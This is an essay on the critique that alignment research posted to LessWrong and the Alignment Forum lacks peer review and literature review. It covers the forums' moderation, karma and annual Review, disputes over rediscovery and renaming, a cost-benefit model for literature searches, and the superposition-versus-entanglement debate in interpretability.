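# The rigor objection to alignment writing on forums: missing literature reviews, overstated claims and friendly readers

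## How alignment forums work and what the rigor objection says

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems, including those more capable than their builders, to pursue the goals people intend. Research on it ranges from mathematical models of agents to experiments on trained language models.

Much alignment research, especially theoretical and conceptual work, first appears as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Nobody assigns reviewers before a post goes up, and no rule requires its author to survey earlier literature. The *rigor objection* is critics' claim that this *forum writing* deserves less trust because it lacks a literature review and *adversarial critique*, meaning criticism by a competent reader who is looking for flaws and has no stake in the conclusion being true. Judging the objection requires knowing what checks the forums do have.

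### Who may post

LessWrong is the older and larger site. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and decision theory, founded it in 2009 for readers of the Sequences, his long series of blog posts on how to reason well. Anyone can open an account, but moderators review every newcomer's first submission and may reject it. New users can write three comments a day and one post a week, and these limits rise as other users vote for what they write.

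LessWrong's lead moderator wrote a guide for new users on how to get a first post approved. A post is more likely to be accepted if it states its point early, shows some grasp of probabilistic reasoning and the other ideas in the Sequences, and responds to existing arguments on the topic. The moderators mostly mean arguments already made on LessWrong, and they may reject a post that ignores them and refer its author to the older posts. They set a particularly high bar for newcomers who write about AI. The guide doesn't ask anyone to search journals or conference proceedings.

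Newer rules deal with text from language models. LessWrong at first barred first-time writers from using it. In 2026 its moderators announced that software would also reject posts by established users if they scored above a threshold for likely machine text, though authors may still include such text in labelled blocks. This screening protects the site from a flood of poor submissions, but it doesn't check whether a human author got the mathematics right.

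The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a stricter companion to LessWrong. The LessWrong team built it and runs both sites on one database, so everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where many more people can comment. According to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, updated in 2021, some 50 to 100 members can post without a check, and each can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member. The team is likely to offer membership only after several members have shown enthusiasm for a person's work.

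Non-members can submit posts to the Alignment Forum. The administrators accept or reject each submission within three days and give at least a sentence of explanation if they reject it. By then the post is already public on LessWrong, where the administrators watch how people react to it. If several members are discussing it, the administrators will probably accept it. The forum was still showing non-members these terms in August 2026.

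The administrators select for interest. The team's rule of thumb is that anything a researcher would bring up at a workshop, or with a colleague in the lab, is welcome on the forum. A bold but flawed conjecture could easily pass that test, and perhaps should, since people bring such conjectures to workshops to have the flaws found. But journals apply a different test, and a reader who takes the forum's selectivity as a sign of correctness is mistaken.

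In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a researcher described a long and opaque membership process that ended in refusal. He had co-written a post for the forum summarising 70 papers on interpretable machine learning, but could not answer the comments on it. A member of the site team replied that members act more as curators than as authors, and that the team almost never invites anyone without a long record of alignment work that the team considers good. Under the rules of August 2021, an author whose post reaches the forum can now join the discussion of it. But insiders still choose the curators from among insiders, which bears on the charge that forum readers are too friendly.

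### How votes decide what people see

Every post and comment has a karma score, which readers raise or lower by voting. LessWrong uses the score to promote some posts and hide others. The standard advice is for readers to vote up what they want to see more of. On comments, they can vote separately on whether they agree, so they can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Posts have only the single score, which combines votes from readers who think the post is right, readers who find it interesting and readers who are glad someone raised the subject.

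Votes also differ in weight, according to a help page on the site by jimrandomh and others. An ordinary vote counts for one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, counts for one point from a new account, six from a user with 1,000 karma, ten at 25,000 and a maximum of sixteen at 500,000. Users earn karma from other users' votes, so the people whose writing the community has liked have the most influence over what it reads next, and an expert who arrives from another field starts with the least. Defenders of this weighting, which the sister site for the effective altruism movement also uses, answer that high karma is a fair sign of good taste in posts and that experienced voters rarely use it to bury sound criticism. They may be right on both points, but an error that the whole community shares would still go uncorrected.

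The people who run the Alignment Forum regard all this as a kind of review. They wrote that journals and conferences may once have been the best way to organise a research field, but that a well-designed forum with immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality" is now more promising. They called this rating "peer review", with the quotation marks in the original.

### The yearly Review

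LessWrong's second, slower check is its annual Review. Each winter, users reassess posts from an earlier year, which are by then one to two years old. LessWrong's page on the Review describes it as "kind of like our site's peer review process". For two weeks users cast preliminary votes, and a post needs two positive ones to continue. For the next month anyone may write reviews, which are comments that evaluate a post in hindsight, and a post needs at least one to continue. In the last two weeks users vote again. Each user has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. The moderators then choose the best posts of the year, largely by the result of this vote.

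The moderator who launched the latest round in December 2025 gave his reasons under the heading *Are we full of bullshit?*. He wrote that every serious field has some way of stopping its members from admiring their own work too much. Mathematics has proof and much of physics has repeatable experiments, but most of what LessWrong discusses allows neither. He concluded that users should return to the posts that excited them and see whether they still make sense.

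LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, on every subject the site covers. Of these, 671 were nominated, and 196, about 4 percent of the year's posts, received at least one written review and a positive vote total. Fifty made the final list. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

A post enters the Review because somebody liked it, and the first question voters answer is how important a contribution it was. In a comment on the launch announcement, one user complained that the Review therefore doesn't try to falsify anything, and proposed an anti-review to find popular posts that turned out to be false or confused. Another user replied that such a list is easy to make by taking the posts that got many votes when they were new and removing those that did well in the Review. This method catches posts whose popularity faded, but it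 is less useful for finding mistakes that readers still believe two years later.

A third user noticed a perverse incentive. Posts with no reviews drop out before the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review helps the post survive, even if the review is damning. But when the site features a post, it also shows any critical review with at least 10 karma. This happened to a post on AI control (methods for getting useful work out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy), one of the leading candidates in the previous round, so people who skim the list of winners now see the objection too.

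### What journals and conferences do differently

When an author submits a manuscript to a journal or machine-learning conference, an editor or program chair picks a few readers who know the subject. These readers write reports, usually anonymously, in which they are supposed to judge whether the claims hold up and how the work relates to what others have published. The author replies and often revises, and the editor or chair accepts or rejects the manuscript. *External review* is the general term for assessment by readers whom someone other than the author chose for their expertise, and funders use it too. The reviewers have to read the work and reach a verdict, and a bad verdict has consequences. On a forum, readers choose what to read, so a post may attract no one competent to judge it, and it stays up even after a devastating comment. Forum comments come after publication, but many machine-learning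 papers are also public before review, because their authors post them online as preprints.

### The objection as an argument

Critics tend to run several complaints together. Set out in order, the argument has four premises.

1. Authors of forum posts seldom search the literature, so they often reach results that earlier published work, the *prior art*, already contains. Reaching a known result without knowing that it is known is *rediscovery*.
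2. Forum posts often have *overstated conclusions*, stronger or more general than the argument or evidence supports.
3. The readers are sympathetic to the authors' outlook, so errors survive.
4. *Comment critique*, the unassigned public criticism that a post receives after publication in comments and reply posts, does not replace external review.

Therefore readers should discount forum writing until outsiders have checked it.

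Much of the quarrel comes from the ambiguity of "discount". On the weak reading, forum writing is less certified, so someone who cannot check a claim personally has less reason to rely on it. On the strong reading, it is less often right. Suppose an author posts a proof on LessWrong, sends the identical text to a journal and sees it accepted a year later. The proof was correct all along, but its acceptance gives a civil servant who cannot follow it a new reason to believe it. During that year, the weak discount applied to the proof even though the author had made no mistake.

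The weak conclusion depends almost entirely on premise 4. Even if all forum authors were careful scholars with hostile readers, an outsider would still lack a signal they could interpret. The conclusion also assumes, though critics often leave this unstated, that external review separates good work from bad to some degree. If reviewers accepted papers at random, acceptance would not be evidence of quality. How well reviewers do in practice is a contested empirical question.

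The strong conclusion needs much more support. It depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, which together mean that authors claim too much and that nobody corrects them. It also needs a comparison with journal papers, because researchers overstate their results there too, and that comparison is easy to get wrong. Suppose reviewers receive 100 manuscripts, of which 60 are sound, and accept 80 percent of the sound ones and 40 percent of the others. They publish 48 sound papers and 16 unsound ones, so 75 percent of the published papers are sound, against 60 percent of the submissions. Unfiltered writing will look worse than filtered writing in this way, whoever wrote it. A higher rate of error in forum posts than in journal articles would therefore show little about the habits of forum authors. A fairer comparison would be between preprints that no reviewer has seen yet and forum posts that present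 a finished argument, leaving out the workshop talk that the Alignment Forum invites.

Premise 1 supports the strong conclusion less than one might expect, because a rediscovered theorem is still true. Ignorance of prior work leads to false conclusions when the older literature contains a counterexample or a failed attempt that would have warned the author off. Otherwise, it mostly wastes effort.

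### Who presses it

The best-known statements of the objection come from people who post on the forums. In 2023 a machine-learning academic published on LessWrong a stylised version of his conversations with safety researchers outside universities. He urged them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning venues. They answered that this was a lot of work and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. He pointed out that they might be missing people they did not know who had valuable expertise. They agreed, but said that they did not know how to write such papers and had no time to learn. He concluded that the problem was incentives, and that funders should make their money conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can read and assess.

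The academic also suggested, in what he called a cynical thought, that researchers who don't publish build a moat, because newcomers have to come and ask them about the work, and more skilled people don't refute it or make it obsolete. Several readers took this as an accusation. One thought it far more likely that the costs of academic publishing really are too high, or that people exaggerate them because the process is boring and frustrating. Another noted that a post anyone can open by following a link isn't much of a moat. The academic replied that he was describing the effect of people's behaviour, not accusing them of bad motives, and that more competition would push them to write more clearly. He also objected to describing academic standards of presentation and rigor as "jumping through hoops", because he thought the phrase overlooked how those standards help the people who follow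 them.

His post is mainly about reach, and on its own it supports the weak conclusion. Other people in the thread went further. A researcher who writes for both the forums and reviewed outlets said it is very easy to believe your work is real progress when reviewers would quickly tear it down as half thought through or as a duplicate of something you have never heard of. That is premise 1 and much of premise 2. Another participant had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some assumed that an author they had never heard of must be unknown for a reason, and some could not say whether a piece was wrong because they could not tell what it meant. These comments are anecdotes, but the second reaction matters because experts cannot give adversarial critique of a text they do not understand.

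A doctoral student in AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford made the most thorough case for the rigor objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, soon after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. He was not a sceptic about AI risk, since he put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. He argued that "high-prestige peer review is the best institution ever invented for collaborative truth-seeking", and that comment sections and vote tallies on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum do not qualify as such review.

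His argument for the fourth claim is that many communities have wanted the best method for sorting true claims from false ones, and nearly every academic discipline has ended up with peer review, so a small group that thinks it can do better from first principles is probably wrong. He defined peer review broadly enough to include cases where everyone with the relevant expertise comes to agree, as physicists did about general relativity. He offered some possible explanations for the fifth claim. Commenters are often not experts, and authors take their concerns less seriously because they cannot prevent publication. When an author and a commenter still disagree after six replies, the post stands and hardly anyone reads the exchange. The community also takes for granted propositions that nobody has defended to the satisfaction of outsiders. He did not claim to know which of these differences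 matter, and he told his readers that they did not know either.

He was more careful about which conclusion he was defending than his tone suggests. He said outright that he had not shown that much unreviewed safety work is incorrect. He advised funders, policymakers and reporters to concentrate on reviewed work, and researchers to keep searching unreviewed posts for claims that would be important if true and try to turn them into papers. This advice applies the weak conclusion to each audience. He did take one step towards the strong conclusion, by describing how a claim can gain acceptance through discussion. A post offers an intuition for the claim, readers decide it is worth investigating, talking about investigating it makes it seem plausible, and soon people are building on it. His example was the belief that a highly capable system trained to imitate humans would probably kill everyone,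 which he thought was false and for which he knew of no reviewed defence.

A reader disputed his evidence about the community's judgment. He had complained that his paper, with a theorem that a certain agent would not aim to kill everyone, received 22 upvotes and one comment on the Alignment Forum. The reader, who liked the paper and had put other work of his on a syllabus, replied that the summary left out strong assumptions about how one could build such an agent and what it believes at the start. The reader added that the standard way academic work goes wrong is by making assumptions that keep a proof tractable but reduce its relevance. The author answered that one of the alleged assumptions, about the human who mentors the agent, was nowhere in the paper. The reader noted this dispute in his comment and stood by the rest. They never settled it, which supports the author's point about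 long threads, but the exchange also shows an informed stranger scrutinising a reviewed result in public.

Others have each focused on one part of the objection. Stephen Casper has argued that work on interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, neglects relevant literature, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell has questioned whether forum audiences are too sympathetic to object.

### The case for forum publishing

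Some readers of the academic's post took the opposite view. One commenter, who had just moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong, thought other fields should adopt the Alignment Forum's way of publishing, which has "all the virtues of peer review without the massive downsides". He argued that waiting months for referee reports greatly slows the exchange of ideas, and that commenters discuss a paper in the open, where others can learn from them, while referees do so in private. Neuroscientists had proposed much the same system around 2003, partly to give reviewers credit for their work, and he thought only habit had stopped them from adopting it. He considered rigor a separate issue, which the site could handle by tagging long, careful work so that readers can tell it from quick notes.

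He has a point about speed and openness, but "all the virtues" is an overstatement. The virtue at issue in premise 4 is that external review assigns the paper a competent reader, whereas a forum post may or may not get one. With 94 people writing reviews in a year of 4,826 posts, many posts will have had no such reader, at least in the Review. Tags would help an outsider only if someone reliable decided which posts deserved them, which would itself be a form of review.

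A second defence is that academic publishing takes time away from useful work. An alignment researcher with an interest in neuroscience, two years into full-time work, wrote that for some people the effort of getting results into a machine-learning conference would halve the useful work they do, or reduce it further if it also changed what they chose to work on. He also argued that academic incentives distort results by leading people to make findings sound misleadingly original and important, and to split one result into several papers. This applies premise 2 to the journals themselves. He believed that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same hours on journal papers. When he read published papers closely and talked to their authors, they told him he might be the first to do so apart from their collaborators and referees.

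The researcher who writes for both kinds of outlet replied that this man was unusually energetic in seeking out experts, and that the typical forum author doesn't seek them out. He also thought the man was weighing the wrong things. Publication is a public good, and most of its benefit goes to other people, so an author who considers only his own gains and losses will publish too little. He would accept a properly written preprint as a first step, since it brings much of the benefit without the delay, though he warned that it brings less feedback.

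## What counts as a rediscovery and when it costs anything

Critics usually put the first premise of the rigor objection more bluntly and accuse forum authors of reinventing the wheel. But they use that phrase for at least five different things, and some of them are harmless. Three questions separate most cases:

- Is the formal object the same? That is, do the equations, algorithms or definitions match once you strip off the names?
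- Does the older work establish the same claim about that object?
- Would knowing the older work have changed what the authors did?

| What critics call "reinventing" | Same formal object? | Same claim established earlier? | Would knowing have changed the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | Yes | Yes | Usually, since the authors could have started from the result |
| Renaming | Yes | Usually | Only the vocabulary |
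| Missing citation | Often | Sometimes | No, because the authors did know |
| Reframing | Equivalent, in another form | Yes, for the core result | It depends on what the new form makes easier |
| Extension with a shared motive | No | No | Possibly, through borrowed methods or warnings |

### Sorting the accusations

A charge of rediscovery is hard to test when the idea in question has no precise definition. In *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, users tried to match their community's concepts to academic ones. One user listed updateless decision theory, a forum proposal on which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. The user thought philosophers had already proposed it as "resolute choice", the idea that a rational agent can adopt a plan and then stick to it. The same user admitted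 to not knowing how updateless decision theory is formally specified, and said that people seem to switch between different senses of it. If so, nobody can yet say whether the formal theory is a rediscovery.

Renaming is easier to identify. The thread's clearest example is a principle that LessWrong users call "conservation of expected evidence". It says that if seeing some evidence would make you more confident in a hypothesis, then failing to see it must make you less confident. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

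P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

Your present confidence is a weighted average of the two confidences you might end up with, so they can't both be higher. Suppose you give H a 30 percent chance, and there is a 25 percent chance of seeing evidence that would raise this to 60 percent. Then not seeing the evidence must lower it to 20 percent, because 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30. The forum principle is the law of iterated expectations, which is in probability textbooks, applied to a yes-or-no hypothesis.

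The user who pointed this out complained that the original post never mentioned the law. Another replied that LessWrong's writers surely hadn't derived it from scratch and had at worst renamed it. That seems right, but a student who knows only the forum's name for the law will still not find the textbook chapter on it. Some renaming is deliberate. According to one LessWrong user, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, gave techniques from psychology catchier names so that participants would find them more intuitive.

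Whether a missing citation marks a rediscovery depends on what the writer knew, and outsiders often have to guess. On LessWrong, the thread *What are some ideas that LessWrong has reinvented* includes a dispute over Yudkowsky's post on why people trade. A critic complained that the post lists several sources of gains from trade without naming comparative advantage, the economic principle that people gain by specialising in what they can produce while giving up the least of other goods. Another user was willing to bet at very good odds that Yudkowsky knew the principle. The critic answered that he should then have put it in the post. The other user replied that leaving it out would make the post badly written but wouldn't make it a reinvention.

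They were both right, because they were asking about different people. Yudkowsky already knew the concept, so leaving it out didn't slow him down, but a reader who knew no economics didn't learn the term that would have led them to the rest of the subject. Sometimes authors say whether they already knew the earlier work. One of the people behind causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what a neural network is doing, said the team had known about a closely related line of work and forgotten to cite it.

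An extension addresses the same question as older work but gives a different answer. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on alignment, developed finite factored sets, a framework for reasoning about cause and effect without fixing in advance which variables matter. A LessWrong user pointed out that many academics were working on causality without predefined variables, and linked to a survey of their field. Another user read this as a claim that academics had already done Garrabrant's work, and objected that the survey described the problem without solving it. The first user said he had meant only that both groups were asking the same question, and that it is hard to improve on a field you don't know. Garrabrant knew the standard theory of causality and built on it. It is fair to ask what the newer literature could have added to his work, but that is a separate question from whether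 he had rediscovered anything.

Some accusations fit none of these categories. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread, one user nominated a popular post about economic growth in poor countries as a reinvention of development economics. Another user found that the post mentioned development economics eleven times and cited texts from the field.

### The case for working it out yourself

Some forum writers think reinvention deserves a better reputation. A LessWrong essay defending reframing used examples from the history of physics. Newton supplied the core of classical mechanics, but modern physicists rely heavily on the later formulations by Lagrange and Hamilton, which describe the same motions in terms of a single quantity, the action. Potential energy began as a trick for speeding up calculations about gravity and is now a basic concept. The essayist argued that people don't see all the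 consequences of what they know, so a new formulation can reveal consequences that were hard to see in the old one.

This is a good argument for reframing, but not for rediscovery. Lagrange knew Newton's mechanics well and could tell which calculations his version made easier. Someone who hasn't read the older version can't make that comparison, and neither can readers who don't know it exists. Historical examples also make reframing look more useful than it is, since reformulations that didn't help tend to be forgotten.

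In the comments on the essay, a reader who had studied Lagrange's book pointed out that Lagrange hadn't built his dynamics on the action. He regarded the version available to him as a mere consequence of the laws of mechanics, and Hamilton introduced the modern one in 1834, two decades after Lagrange's death. The essayist had got some of the history wrong, and the reader, who knew the literature, corrected it for free but didn't think the mistake affected the main argument.

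Another commenter objected to the accusation that forum authors "pretend" to discover things, since people who don't know about an earlier idea sincerely believe that theirs is new. He still wanted readers to point out the earlier versions, in a helpful spirit, because this connects the idea to what others know. One commenter recalled a writer's description of his religious school, where everyone celebrated when a student came up with an argument that an earlier scholar had made, because doing so showed that the student was getting the hang of the subject. The older the scholar, the more they celebrated.

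That story shows why rediscovery can be educational. Deriving a result teaches you why each assumption is there, which you can miss when reading a proof. The exercise is useful whether or not anyone has done it before. But students don't announce their exercises as discoveries, and the school in the story had teachers who recognised the old argument.

An Effective Altruism Forum post on whether to read the literature before writing added that a crowd of partly informed people might do better than people who have all read the same papers. The author compared this to machine learning, where programmers often get better predictions by combining many models, each trained on part of the data, than by training a single complex model on all of it. The author also noted that many highly creative scientists stress the value of working things out from scratch.

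The author himself gave the best counterexample. If a crowd guesses the weight of a large object and only a few people know that it's hollow, one of those few will beat the average of everybody else. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but people who haven't read the literature tend to overlook the same things. A sceptical reader said this matched his experience, and that most uninformed posts simply miss key considerations and aren't creative. The author replied that somebody who misses known considerations might still spot a new one. He tentatively proposed writing the post first, then reading the literature and revising the post before publishing it.

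Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, gave the most practical defence in the LessWrong thread. He argued that time spent reading earlier thinkers is time not spent trying to figure out the answer, and that it is "nuts" to insist that people read everything before they start thinking. He often assumes that he is reinventing something and carries on, because looking for the original isn't worth his time. If a commenter then points him to the earlier work, he is grateful and has no regrets.

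This is hard to fault as a policy for how one researcher spends working hours, but it depends on a commenter with the right knowledge happening to read the post.

### Lost weeks, split vocabularies and misled readers

The best-documented case of lost time concerns Redwood Research, an alignment non-profit founded in 2021. One of its early projects used adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. Redwood wanted a system that would never write a passage in which somebody gets injured. Its staff reported in September 2022 that they had fallen well short and that even random samples contained failures.

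In spring 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum. They called the failure "wholly unsurprising" because hundreds or even thousands of machine-learning researchers had been trying and failing to build similar defences for almost a decade. They thought a more thorough literature review and some conversations with specialists could have saved considerable time and money.

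Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, disagreed with much of this. He wrote that any ambitious project that fails can be described afterward as an obvious failure, and that people had advised him against several of his own most successful projects. He expected that a random machine-learning researcher would have called Redwood's problem infeasible, but he wouldn't have counted that as a reason to drop it. He thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem and executed badly. The critics replied that they didn't object to the choice of problem, and conceded that too much reading beforehand might lead researchers to dismiss ideas too easily.

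Steinhardt described the lost weeks in his next reply. After its first paper, which the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted, Redwood tried simpler versions of the problem. The team gave up after several months, and he thought it should have been able to decide that after one or two. He attributed some of the delay to unfamiliarity with the literature. The team had been stuck for a few weeks on something "isomorphic to a standard gradient hacking issue", meaning it had the same structure as a problem specialists already knew. He believed, though he wasn't certain, that Redwood came to care quite a bit more about related literature as a result.

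He didn't describe the issue further, and the phrase is ambiguous. On alignment forums, "gradient hacking" usually means that a model manipulates its own training. But he may well have meant a different problem, long known to researchers who study adversarial attacks, in which a defence seems to work only because it hides the signal that attackers use to find weaknesses.

His account deserves some weight, because he advised the work and was defending Redwood when he gave it. But it's one person's recollection, with no count of people or hours, and it supports a narrower lesson than the critics drew. Nobody in the thread showed that Redwood had repeated an earlier project. One researcher pointed to similar work on text models at Meta and elsewhere but agreed that Redwood's wasn't duplicative, so the project as a whole was an extension. The rediscovery came during the project, when the team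 ran into a known obstacle. Reading the literature could have helped them identify that obstacle, though it wouldn't have told them whether to attempt the project.

Renaming a concept wastes time more slowly. It does little damage while both groups know both names, but newcomers who learn only one name will miss work published under the other when they search, with no sign that it exists. Interpretability researchers' use of the word *superposition* is a disputed example.

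Rediscovery also causes problems for readers. Steinhardt has pointed out that when authors don't explain how a post relates to existing work, readers who know that work can't easily tell whether the post is worth their time. They may have to read all of it to find out that it has nothing new for them. Readers who don't know the older work may credit the author with a breakthrough, or assume an idea is untested when others have spent years testing it.

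The economist Robin Hanson, who writes for both academics and the public, thinks the loss is larger than that. In *Situate Your Essay*, he described an academic norm that authors should cite the closest earlier work on their topic, even if it didn't influence them, and explain what they add to it. Although he doesn't admire academia in general, he argued that this norm lets insight accumulate, while public intellectuals, who don't follow it, keep repeating what others have said many times. At the end of the essay, he reported that he had looked for an earlier statement of this point and found none. An economist who had spent 18 years in research replied that academics take the norm to absurd lengths, attaching strings of references to trivial statements.

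### When a search pays for itself

Whether an author should search for prior work depends on how long the search takes, how much work it might save and how likely it is to succeed. As an invented example, suppose a thorough search takes 10 hours, the project will take 200 hours, and finding prior art would save 70 percent of the work, or 140 hours. If *p* is the chance that the search finds it, the expected saving is 140 × *p* hours, so the search is worthwhile when *p* is above about 7 percent.

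For a post that takes only 5 hours to write, finding prior art would save the author at most 3.5 hours, so a 10-hour search would take the author more time than it saves, even if it were certain to succeed. The search could still save time overall once readers are counted. If it finds prior work, and a link to that work saves each interested reader half an hour, 13 readers are enough to make up the remaining 6.5 hours. If the search has only an even chance of success, it takes 33 readers. Authors who count only their own hours will therefore search too little, just as they will publish too little.

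The 7 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. A search succeeds only if the prior art exists and the searcher recognises it. If there is an even chance that it exists, the searcher has to find it at least one time in seven when it does, which may be optimistic if the older literature uses different words. The figure also depends on how much time a find saves. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026), a retrospective by a researcher who used to campaign for such sections on LessWrong, argues that the academic literature often has useful ideas but seldom the exact answer you want, and that people who dismissed AI safety work as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong. If a typical find saves 10 percent of a 200-hour project instead of 70 percent, the search needs a 50 percent chance of success to break even.

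The former campaigner also came to think that searching is harder than it looks. In 2022 the campaigner hoped that requiring a related-work section would make authors read, and so stop several people from deriving the same results separately. Several years of reviewing for machine-learning conferences weakened that hope. Authors learned some names but seldom searched systematically, and many seemed to have read only the abstracts of papers they described. Junior researchers often didn't know how to read a paper quickly and check that they had understood it. If a novice needs 40 hours for the search in the invented example, the break-even chance rises from 7 percent to 29 percent.

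For a 5-hour post, an author who writes first and searches the literature before publication risks little time and keeps the benefit of a fresh look. For a 200-hour project, searching that late could waste the 140 hours that the search was supposed to save. A researcher could compromise by working on the problem for a few days, long enough to form some ideas and learn which words to search for, before going to the literature.

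### Searching with language models

Language models could considerably change whether a literature search is worth the effort. One reader of Hanson's essay recommended giving a draft to Claude, Anthropic's model, and asking whom the draft would cite if it were an academic paper and which of its points others had already made. He estimated that models have made this kind of search 10 to 100 times easier, and that this step provides 90 percent of the value of a full literature review. A professor in the same discussion said that she or he may now send students an AI overview of their question before the first meeting, so that they don't spend it going over familiar ground.

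If the reader is right about the speed, a search that took 10 hours now takes between 6 minutes and an hour. For the 200-hour project, an hour's search is worth doing if it has a 0.7 percent chance of success, so there is hardly any excuse for skipping it. The change matters more for the 5-hour post, where an hour's search is worth doing if the chance of success is above 29 percent, and a 6-minute search if it is above 3 percent. Byrnes's 2023 remark that digging for the original isn't worth his time would then be out of date for many posts.

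The reader offered no test of the 90 percent figure, on which the calculations depend. To test it, someone could give a model drafts of posts whose prior art specialists have already identified, then count how many of the known papers it finds. They would also need to count irrelevant or invented references, since an author loses time chasing those. Renamed results would be the most interesting test cases, because a keyword search misses them, while a model that has read both literatures might recognise the same equation under another name.

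Authors also have to read the papers they find. Another of Hanson's readers liked the idea of letting AI tools do the literature review, but noted that this wouldn't force writers to do the reading, which he considered important. In 2026, the former campaigner for related-work sections made the same complaint about researchers, who can now produce such a section with even less engagement than before. With a model, an author can learn in a few minutes that a forum result may resemble a theorem from the 1980s, but still has to open the older paper and check whether the object and the claim are the same.

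## Interpretability research and the older machine-learning literature

The most detailed accusations of reinvention in alignment research concern interpretability. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made many of them in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, twelve posts he published on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in early 2023. In the fifth post, he discussed the blind spots of interpretability researchers motivated by AI safety, who he thought had reinvented, reframed or renamed several lines of work that other machine-learning researchers had begun years earlier.

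Casper had recently co-written a survey of interpretability methods. Only one of its 21 subsections dealt with circuits, the small groups of connected neurons that were then the safety community's favourite subject. That community had done a significant part of the work in only four subsections. Casper had also often heard its members advise junior researchers to dive into projects without reading much first. He belonged to the community himself, and he later told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that he thought it was great but sometimes a little too eager to rename and rehash existing work.

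### Superposition and entanglement

Casper's longest case concerns a common obstacle in interpretability. Researchers would like each neuron to stand for one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", described such neurons with colleagues in 2017 and called them *polysemantic* in a 2020 article. The article also used *superposition* for the way a network spreads its concepts across shared neurons.

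Casper equated both terms with *entanglement*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had used since 2012 for much the same problem. By 2020 there was a large literature on disentangling representations, and Casper considered its vocabulary much more standard than Olah's. He complained that the 2017 article didn't discuss this literature and that the 2020 article mentioned it only in passing, without a citation.

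A small example can test whether the terms mean the same thing. The state of a layer with two neurons is a point on a plane, whose coordinates are the two neurons' activities. In this example, the network represents a *feature*, such as "there is a cat in the picture", by moving the point in a particular direction, and further when the feature is stronger.

Let the cat direction be (0.71, 0.71) and the car direction (−0.71, 0.71). These are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. A picture with cat strength 3 and car strength 1 gives the neurons the values 1.41 and 2.83. Neither value is the strength of either feature, and the second neuron rises for both cats and cars, so the features are entangled. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them and gives the coordinates 3 and 1.

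Now add foxes, and space the three directions evenly at 120 degrees, so that the cosine of the angle between any two is −0.5:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- fox: (−0.5, −0.87)

Rotating the axes doesn't change the angles between directions, so the directions still overlap, and two axes can't give separate readings for three features anyway. The usual way to read a feature is to measure how far the point lies along that feature's direction. For a picture with cat strength 2, car strength 1 and no fox, the point is (1.5, 0.87) and the readings are 1.5 for cat, 0 for car and −1.5 for fox, so the car is missed. If all three strengths are 1, the point is (0, 0), the same as when all three are 0, so no method can recover the strengths from the neurons alone.

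Feature strengths can sometimes still be recovered if the features are *sparse*, meaning that few are present at once. If a picture contains only a cat, of strength 2, the readings are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative readings to zero gives the right answer. If strengths are never negative and at least one of the three is always zero, every point on the plane corresponds to exactly one combination of strengths, though finding it takes more than a simple reading.

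So Casper's identity holds for polysemanticity but not for superposition. He described entanglement to Filan as any case without a one-to-one match between neurons and concepts, which covers both examples. Polysemanticity is the same condition seen from a single neuron, so the charge of renaming is fair there. Superposition is narrower. Casper said in the interview that a layer exhibits it when the directions for its concepts aren't all perpendicular. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, which requires a network to have more features than dimensions, and they note that methods that reduce the number of dimensions can't recover those features. On either definition, the three-feature layer is in superposition and the two-feature layer isn't.

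The difference matters for choosing a method. A method that only rearranges the two neurons can solve the cat-and-car problem but cannot find the fox. To find it, a researcher needs more outputs than neurons, plus an assumption such as sparsity. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular in 2023, describe a layer's activity using many more units than the layer has neurons, with only a few active at a time.

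The entanglement literature is still relevant. In the two-feature case a rotation exists, but a method has to find it without being told which direction represents "cat". Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that, without some assumption about the data or the model, no unsupervised method can be guaranteed to find the right one. That result matters to anyone who hopes to read features off a network's activity.

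Superposition has close prior art, which Casper cited. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. They showed that the embedding of a word with several senses, such as *tie*, is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for each sense, and they called this sum a superposition. They then recovered the senses with sparse coding, which represents each vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had about 2,000 items, far more than the embeddings had dimensions.

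By the tests from the previous section, this is nearly the same formal object as the three-feature layer, and its method is close to the one interpretability researchers took up seven years later. The main difference is that Arora and colleagues studied superposition in word vectors rather than in the neurons inside a network. They had also already used the words "polysemous" and "superposition". The safety researchers were using terms from an older literature, though not the one Casper had in mind, rather than inventing a private vocabulary.

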